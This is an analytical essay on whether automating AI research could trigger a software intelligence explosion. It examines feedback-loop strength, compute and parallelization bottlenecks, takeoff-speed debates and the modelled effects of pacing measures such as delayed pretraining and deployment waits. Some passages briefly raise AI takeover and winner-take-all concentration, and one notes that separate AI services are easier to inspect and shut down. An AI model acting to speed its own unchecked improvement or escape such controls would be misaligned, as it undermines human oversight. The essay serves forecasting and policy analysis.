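A laboratory has two obvious ways to try to reduce the delay caused by long training runs. It can keep improving the same model after its main training run, with further training or better tools, or it can use more efficient algorithms to shorten the run. A method that makes training three times as efficient could produce a model of the old standard in one month instead of three, but the model would be no better. If the laboratory divides the gain equally between speed and quality, the run still takes just over seven weeks.

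Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats retraining and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software explosion. It concludes that both would slow progress but laboratories could plausibly work around them. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about retraining. They found no direct evidence of how tightly slow processes limit research, and they don't know how far the workarounds can go. Outsiders can at least watch whether the time between a company's training runs is getting shorter.

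### A growth spurt

A loop can lose strength because AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two necessary processes whose computing costs add. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 90 for a process that AI can improve and 10 for one that it can't. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency adds 2 per cent to research effort, and that each 1 per cent gain in the first process makes it 1 per cent harder to improve. The loop strength starts at 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, because the first process uses 90 per cent of the computing.

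| Efficiency of the AI-assisted process | Total computing needed | Growth rate of overall efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 11.4 | 0.2 |

For the first two doublings, this looks just like the beginning of an explosion. Growth peaks soon afterwards, when the assisted process is 4.5 times as efficient as at the start, and then declines. The total gain can never reach tenfold, because the other process still needs its 10 units. This is one way to produce the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

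Loop strength is still about 1.3 when overall growth peaks, so an analyst who watched only the AI-assisted process would not notice that growth had started to slow. Each process's share of the computing is a better warning sign. The process that AI can't improve takes 10 per cent of the computing at the start, 31 per cent after two doublings and 64 per cent after four.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. They also describe a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. AI agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per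 cent of speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a newer model might get much further before its progress stops. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that spending ten times as much on agents would produce close to ten times as many discoveries.

The usual reply, based on the model by Davidson and colleagues, is that AI will take over the remaining work fast enough to keep research speeding up despite the bottleneck. Suppose people do 10 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly. Research can then go at most ten times as fast as before. The human part always sets a limit, but if it halves every year, that limit rises to 20 times the original speed after one year and 40 times after two.

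An analyst has to distinguish AI that gets better at its existing tasks from AI that takes on new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "efficiency" for research output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do, and "capability" for the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, research is still held up by the tasks that humans have to do. Capability gains reduce the number of those tasks.

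The reply is sound, but its conclusion depends on the condition "fast enough". In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automation advances in both hardware and software research. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, acknowledge that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would delay the rest.

### Running short of experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI supplies millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, how much they can achieve depends on how well research labor can substitute for computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below one, they are complements,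 and the scarce input limits output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. It used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. A software explosion would then be possible if the growth in AI researchers outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

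They then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments need more computing as the models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't help in this version, because they increase the effective computing for experiments and for the largest models equally. A software explosion would be possible only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and point out that if it were true, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion.

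So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as the input. The second estimate also has worse data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they say the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The ratio itself is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments the other 90 per cent. The definitions differ, but not by enough to remove the doubt.

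Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much faster AI software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but no extra computing. The table shows the results for several elasticities, assuming that researchers and computing start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
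| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

The 0.7 comes from a study of American manufacturing, and Forethought thinks the resulting limit is implausibly low for AI. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small models, and manufacturing has no real equivalent of those savings. Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought's own guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, a thousand times as much AI labour would still make research about ten times as fast, so the shortage would matter mainly in the later stages.

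Forethought answers the argument about near-frontier experiments with evidence from the previous decade. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which extra staff couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder shortage, because rapid growth in staff could have hidden its effect.

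New algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If discoveries help mainly on ever larger training runs, a laboratory with fixed computing would gain much less from them. Past estimates of the return to research would also be too high, because they come from years when computing was growing fast. But laboratories may have found methods suited to large computers because they were looking for them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on those chips.

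Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion despite limited computing. Here, an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. The wide range seems right, because the manufacturing studies Forethought criticizes typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, and nobody has observed a thousandfold change.

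Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the internet won't provide new data fast enough to sustain even AI's present rate of improvement. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check much of AI research, while biology often needs slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage may therefore hold back AI's broad abilities more than the loop.

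### How many researchers can work at once

If AI reaches the level of an expert researcher and costs about as much to run as current models, there will be no shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them. But extra researchers don't speed up progress if they only repeat each other's discoveries.

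In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) asks how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start the next round. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology, and includes Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

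In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work. If a laboratory has 2 million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000 of them, doubling the 2 million adds nothing, but doubling its ability to coordinate them doubles the useful workforce. Some steps also have to happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips shorten a single experiment.

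The outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags behind that number but still improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

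We can't use historical returns to research to distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so there is little evidence of what happens when researchers are abundant.

Trammell gives several reasons why AI might do better than people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, so coordination could improve greatly in a single jump. AI researchers can become smarter as well as more numerous. Developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than people's, although today's copies share the same biases. A single jump raises the limit without removing it, but it could be large enough to keep the limit out of reach for the whole forecast period.

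The limit is easy to test for. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed time. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Fixing the time matters because over a longer period the easy improvements run out, which looks much the same as agents repeating each other's work.

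### Ceilings and fresh starts

Every loop must weaken eventually, because computing has physical limits. Chan and colleagues say that the return to research must at some point fall below one, but that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. A particular research approach may stop producing gains much sooner.

Burtsev represents this by giving an approach a limit, X, on the scale of capability x. Research gets harder as the remaining distance shrinks:

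σ = β/(X − x)

Halving the distance to the limit doubles the difficulty and, other things equal, halves R. R is below one close enough to the limit, no matter how strong the loop was before.

Burtsev's scenarios use a scale on which today's AI is at 0 and the limit of the present approach is at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across valuable tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The share of AI's contribution that survives starts at half and rises as AI improves. Only *a*, the potential gain from better AI, differs between the rows.

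| Potential gain, a | Highest R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and chose the other values to produce different patterns, so these are not forecasts. In the middle row, R is above one only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale, well before AGI, and it never exceeds 1.06. The wait for AGI still falls by almost half, because a loop slightly below the threshold also adds a lot of progress and the laboratory keeps whatever it has gained. A drop in R below one therefore doesn't mean that the loop no longer matters.

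Buildings and electricity can impose a different kind of ceiling, which delays AI without changing R. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when the AGI software is ready, it takes almost 16 more years to reach what superintelligence needs. In the middle row, the superintelligence software would be ready in under 12 years. The sign of this problem would be a growing number of designs that work in small tests but are too expensive to build at full size.

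A new approach can restart a loop that has faded. In the middle row, R is about 0.75 when AI reaches AGI. If someone then discovered an architecture that moved the limit from 1 to 2, R would jump to about 2.2, with no change in how good the AI was or how much of its work survived. AI progress could therefore come in several bursts, each ending as one approach nears its limit. In the data, each further gain would take more resources towards the end of a burst and fewer when the next approach arrived.

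Whether the loop can restart itself depends on who finds the new approach. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will be good at the measurable improvements that use up an approach and worse at the major breakthroughs that replace it. In that case, the loop would have to wait after each burst for human researchers to find a new approach, though they allow that an AI might come across a breakthrough while searching for higher benchmark scores.

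## What the answer implies for takeoff

A feedback loop through software alone could improve AI a great deal within a year and then stop. A loop that also passes through chips and factories would start slowly but could improve AI much more. Two analysts who agree on the facts may therefore forecast different takeoffs, one short and sharp and the other long, because the first counts only software as part of the system and the second also counts chip factories. Their choice also affects who they expect to lead in the end and how much difference they expect a delay at one company to make.

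### Speed

Ord describes growth as a series of rounds, each with a gain and a duration. Capability becomes infinite by some date only if the gains add up without limit while the durations add up to a finite total. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and capability passes every finite level in that time even if each round adds the same small amount. But if the second round takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a million rounds take about 14 years and the total time grows without limit. Capability then stays finite on every date, however large the gains are.

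Most of the equations that predict infinite growth assume that each improvement feeds back immediately. Suppose instead that improvements arrive in three-month rounds, and that each round adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in 15 months. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months. Including the delay is more realistic and keeps capability finite, but growth is still extremely fast.

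Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that each round makes software 30 per cent better, that the first takes a year, and that each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. Without a minimum duration, software would become infinitely good after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the forecast is the same for just over nine years, by which time software is over 500 times better. Growth then settles at 30 per cent a month, and after ten years software is about 5,800 times better.

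This is one version of a sequence that Ord finds plausible. Progress starts at the steady percentage rate human researchers can manage, speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, and continues at a much higher steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off near a ceiling. Both the shortest possible round and the ceiling depend on what the loop passes through.

| What the loop improves | Time for one round | What would probably stop it |
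|---|---|---|
| The code around a fixed model | Seconds | The abilities of the model |
| Pretraining, the main first stage of training | Months | The best possible algorithm for the available chips and data |
| The methods for printing the finest chips | Decades | The limits of silicon, then of energy and materials |

The times are Ord's examples. He expects the very short loops to run out quickly, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. The loops' ceilings could also be far apart. The best possible neural network might use a chip poorly compared with some unknown method, and the best silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows. An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence.

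The choice of boundary affects the forecast. Suppose that algorithms can become at most 1,000 times more efficient on existing chips. If efficiency triples every year, reaching that limit takes a little over six years. If AI makes software research ten times as fast, it takes seven and a half months. An analyst who includes only software in the system would then declare the takeoff over. One who also includes chips would expect slower progress to follow, which might speed up again as the much better software is used in chip design and factories.

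Progress doesn't have to accelerate indefinitely to be dangerous. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year.

Ord also warns against inferring the growth law from a chart. Suppose a measure grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, the measure will grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity, though many people would expect it to. Data alone can't show whether growth is heading for infinity without an assumption about the law it will follow. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report how long their rounds take, particularly for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. This is sensible, because a laboratory could record those times much more easily than it could measure an elasticity.

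Whether progress looks explosive also depends on how it is measured. A system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite once it stops making them, which may be a fairly ordinary achievement. Efficiency could also grow enormously without making AI better at work whose results nobody can score, so AI might still be worse than people at some things even after a software explosion is complete.

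### Gradual or sudden

The best-known case for a gradual takeoff is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will probably have built one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one, so progress will already have sped up by the time the excellent one arrives. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

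Yudkowsky based his threshold view on the nuclear pile, where little happened until one more layer made the reaction self-sustaining. He also pointed to human evolution, in which a modest change to the brains of apes produced a species that went to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every step, so a similar jump is less likely.

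Crossing the threshold need not cause a jump, because gains hardly grow from round to round when loop strength is only just above one. Later growth depends on how quickly loop strength keeps rising. If a round takes three months and loop strength rises by 0.025 per round after the crossing, the gain per round is about 2.3 times larger after two years. With a rise of 0.25 per round, it is about 300 times larger. A laboratory in either case crosses the same threshold and has weaker AI beforehand. Christiano's argument is convincing about this order of events, but it is much less informative about how long the mediocre stage lasts.

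The evidence from 2026 fits this reading. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while people still did some of the most important work, so weaker self-improvers did come first. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano himself was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause. A short mediocre stage is still a stage, so this does not vindicate the threshold view, but it does suggest that a "gradual" takeoff is probably not reassuring.

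Part of the dispute is about where to draw the system's boundary. Christiano measures the world economy, while Yudkowsky had a single project in mind. Suppose AI research in a few laboratories speeds up gradually while factories, hospitals and most offices change little. World output might then go straight from ordinary growth to doubling in one year. By Christiano's test that takeoff would be fast, even though people in the laboratories would have seen it build up for years.

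Takeoff could also take longer if some skills lag behind the rest. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and splits researchers' judgment into two skills. One is guessing which small experiments will still work at full size, which a laboratory can check fairly easily. The other is knowing whether what the experiments measure is worth having. In the simulation, AI can replace top experts in nearly all office work by June 2027 if it improves at both skills equally quickly, and by February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast. The size of that lag is a guess, but the difference in dates shows how much of an apparent disagreement about how sudden takeoff will be may come down to one ability that is hard to test.

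### One project or many

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected the gains from self-improvement to stay mostly inside the project that made them. He noted that AI programs with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned, and that an AI's changes to its own design would be even harder for others to use. Hanson argued that gains would spread through trade and copying, because systems that could share parts and knowledge would outcompete those that could not. He therefore expected that no UberTool would far outpace the rest of the world.

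Burtsev's model of coupled laboratories gives a way to compare these positions. With two equal laboratories, each unit of improvement at one might lead to 0.8 units there in the next round and 0.3 at the other. The total is 1.1 units, so improvements grow from round to round across the pair, although they would shrink at either laboratory alone.

The same figures determine what happens to a lead. Suppose one laboratory makes an extra improvement of one unit. After one round it has 0.8 and its rival has 0.3, a lead of 0.5. After two rounds they have 0.73 and 0.48, a lead of 0.25. The total grows by a tenth each round while the lead halves. In general, each round multiplies the total by the amount a laboratory keeps per unit plus the amount it passes on, and multiplies the lead by the difference between those amounts.

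| Kept | Passed to the other | Total multiplies by | Lead multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A lead grows only in the last row. Yudkowsky's outcome therefore requires a loop inside one laboratory that is strong enough to outweigh whatever leaks out. In the fifth row, each laboratory could take off alone, but neither would widen a lead over the other. Most of the table fits Hanson's view of concentration better than Yudkowsky's, including some rows where growth is much faster than Hanson expected.

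Secrecy lowers the 0.3 figure. If both laboratories stop publishing, keep their staff and protect their models from theft, and this brings the figure below 0.2, the pair no longer amplifies. Open publication raises the figure, which speeds up the pair and shrinks any lead faster. Secrecy therefore slows the industry as a whole but helps whichever laboratory is ahead to stay there. A policy that treats slowing progress and reducing its concentration as one goal will face this trade-off.

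One laboratory can lower the combined factor considerably on its own by sharing less. Suppose it cuts what it passes on to 0.1 but still learns from a rival that passes on 0.3. The combined factor falls to about 0.97, just below the threshold, and the secretive laboratory ends up with about 1.7 times as much of each improvement as its open rival. Each laboratory therefore has a strong private reason for secrecy, even if all of them would progress faster without it.

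The joint loop also gets harder to stop as more laboratories join. If five laboratories each keep 0.8, they reach the threshold when each passes on just 0.05 to each of the others. This assumes that the laboratories find different improvements. If all five would have found the same trick within a month anyway, hearing about it from a competitor adds very little.

Burtsev also runs fuller simulations, each with three laboratories or blocs. Laboratories that keep most of their gains to themselves reach AGI after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later. An open group puts in a fifth less effort and has a longer delay in its loop, but reaches AGI after 9.8 years and superintelligence 2.8 years later. Blocs in a global race put in a fifth more effort than the closed laboratories. They reach AGI soonest, after 9.0 years, but take another 4.5 years to reach superintelligence because improvements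 take a full year to return through the loop. Burtsev chose all of these settings to separate the mechanisms, and nobody has measured the real values.

The evidence so far on real transfer points towards Hanson. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies with similar chips and staff might stay close without learning anything from each other. But Yudkowsky's reason for expecting little exchange now looks weak, since most language models have similar designs and a company can train its own model on the answers of another company's model, which is called distillation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that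 Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, which would mean that the 0.3 is falling between American and Chinese companies.

The leader's advantage in ability can also grow while its lead in time stays constant. If progress becomes ten times as fast and rivals stay three months behind, the leader is ahead by what used to take two and a half years. Ord lists this among the dangers because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Hanson could be right during a fast takeoff only if copying sped up as well.

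In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI is better understood as a growing collection of services than as a single improving agent. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating text, designing a circuit or testing code. Some services develop others, so the collection can improve faster and faster even if no agent in it wants to improve itself or works on its own code.

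This is the case of programs A and B on a larger scale, and it makes almost no difference to a forecast of speed, because the dominant eigenvalue depends on how strongly the parts improve each other, regardless of who or what does the work. Much current practice looks like Drexler's description. For years, AI companies have used separate models to write code for filtering data or to make operations on their chips more efficient, though they also build general agents that do many jobs.

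Drexler's account is more useful on control. Inspectors can test a service that does one job, and a company can shut it down without losing the rest. The account doesn't settle how concentrated AI would be, because a thousand services could belong to a thousand companies or all run inside one. A laboratory that sold nothing to outsiders and whose services strongly improved each other would be the single project Yudkowsky describes, even though it was made up of the separate services Drexler describes.

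### Delaying one part

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He called six weeks very substantial for companies so close together.

A six-week delay to the model in question delays AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

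The gap arises because only the training run stops. In the model, Anthropic's staff and existing AI models keep finding better algorithms, which the run can use when it starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this stored-up progress an algorithmic overhang. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a six-week delay makes the run about 13 per cent more efficient.

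Anthropic loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. The loss can be estimated with a rough calculation, much simpler than the AI Futures simulation. If the new model would have made research 5 per cent faster, working at the old speed for 42 days puts the company two days behind. A three-day loss would require a speedup of about 8 per cent.

Those are small speed-ups for a new generation of models. On the calibration from METR's researchers, one point on the Epoch index equals about a 9 per cent rise in research effort. If research sped up by the same percentage, and the delay left Anthropic's researchers with a model five points worse for the whole six weeks, the loss would be about two weeks. The short estimate is plausible if further training keeps the existing models nearly as good as the missing one would have been. One commenter on StanislavKrym's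 post suspected something similar, asking whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway.

ronbodkin says the simulation also takes computing growth from a fixed projection that doesn't respond to AI progress, and considers this reasonable for about two years. That puts chips outside the boundary. If Anthropic lost customers because a model was late, and so had less money for chips, the simulation would miss that part of the delay. The omission is probably minor over two years.

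Measures that act on every round, or on the research itself, have a larger effect. The next table lists the AI Futures Project's median estimates for four of them.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for research | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research |
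| Cap the computing used for capabilities research at 15 per cent | About a year, to an intelligence explosion |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, and only to research aimed at making later models more capable. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait applies throughout the takeoff. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

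Waits add up over successive models, so later milestones are delayed more. Lifland expects the longer wait to delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The 126-day and 37-day delays are only two or three times as long as a single wait, regardless of the number of models, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. On these figures, Amodei's waiting period would fall far short of the extra year or two he hoped to gain from pacing.

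His comparison of the waiting period to a control rod is a little off, because a control rod absorbs neutrons and so lowers k, the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, while a wait mainly lengthens the time between generations. In Burtsev's terms, the wait increases the delay but doesn't change the reproduction number. If three-month rounds depended entirely on the newest model, a 60-day wait would make each round about two-thirds longer, but the gains would still grow from one round to the next.

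The cap on computing has a larger effect because it slows the researchers and their AI models continuously. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. Capping that share at 15 per cent would remove more than three-quarters of it. They call their estimate of a year rough, and it depends heavily on how well AI researchers can manage without experiments, which is one of the least settled quantities in the field.

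A limit on pretraining has the same weakness as Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems. If better tools and later training can produce most of the improvement, the loop continues despite the limit.

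All of this treats the company's research as the whole system. If the whole system is the industry, Anthropic's delay might not postpone dangerous capabilities, because a competitor could reach them first. The delay could still change which company does. Anthropic also used part of that time to protect the model's weights, which, if it works, closes one route by which improvements reach other laboratories. In the model of two laboratories, a lasting reduction in how much improvement passes between them could matter more than a six-week delay.

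### How to word the forecast

"Anthropic's pause delays dangerous AI by six weeks" is wrong, and "by two or three days" is incomplete. A careful forecast gives the boundary, the period, the inputs it holds fixed and the regime, meaning whether the loop's gains are growing, fading or up against a delay or ceiling. For example:

If Anthropic's models, researchers and software are counted as one system, starting this run six weeks late postpones dangerous capabilities by about two to three days. This estimate covers the next two years and assumes that computing stays on its projected path, competitors don't change their behaviour, research continues, and AI is already speeding up that research.

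Each clause is specific enough to dispute. Someone who thinks a late model would cost Anthropic revenue will object to the fixed path for computing. Someone more worried about other companies will want a wider boundary, and may conclude that the delay is zero.

A forecast of growth needs the same four parts. Without them, "AI will improve itself explosively" could mean that software at one laboratory will speed up until it reaches the best algorithms for existing chips, or that the world's chip factories will keep multiplying for decades. Two people could disagree about the forecast and both be right because they interpreted it differently.

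The regime is the hardest part to determine. Estimates of loop strength for a frontier laboratory in 2026 run from about 0.2 to nearly 1.2, so a forecaster can't yet name one regime with confidence. It is better to give two forecasts, one for each side of the threshold, with a probability for each, than a single average that fits neither regime.
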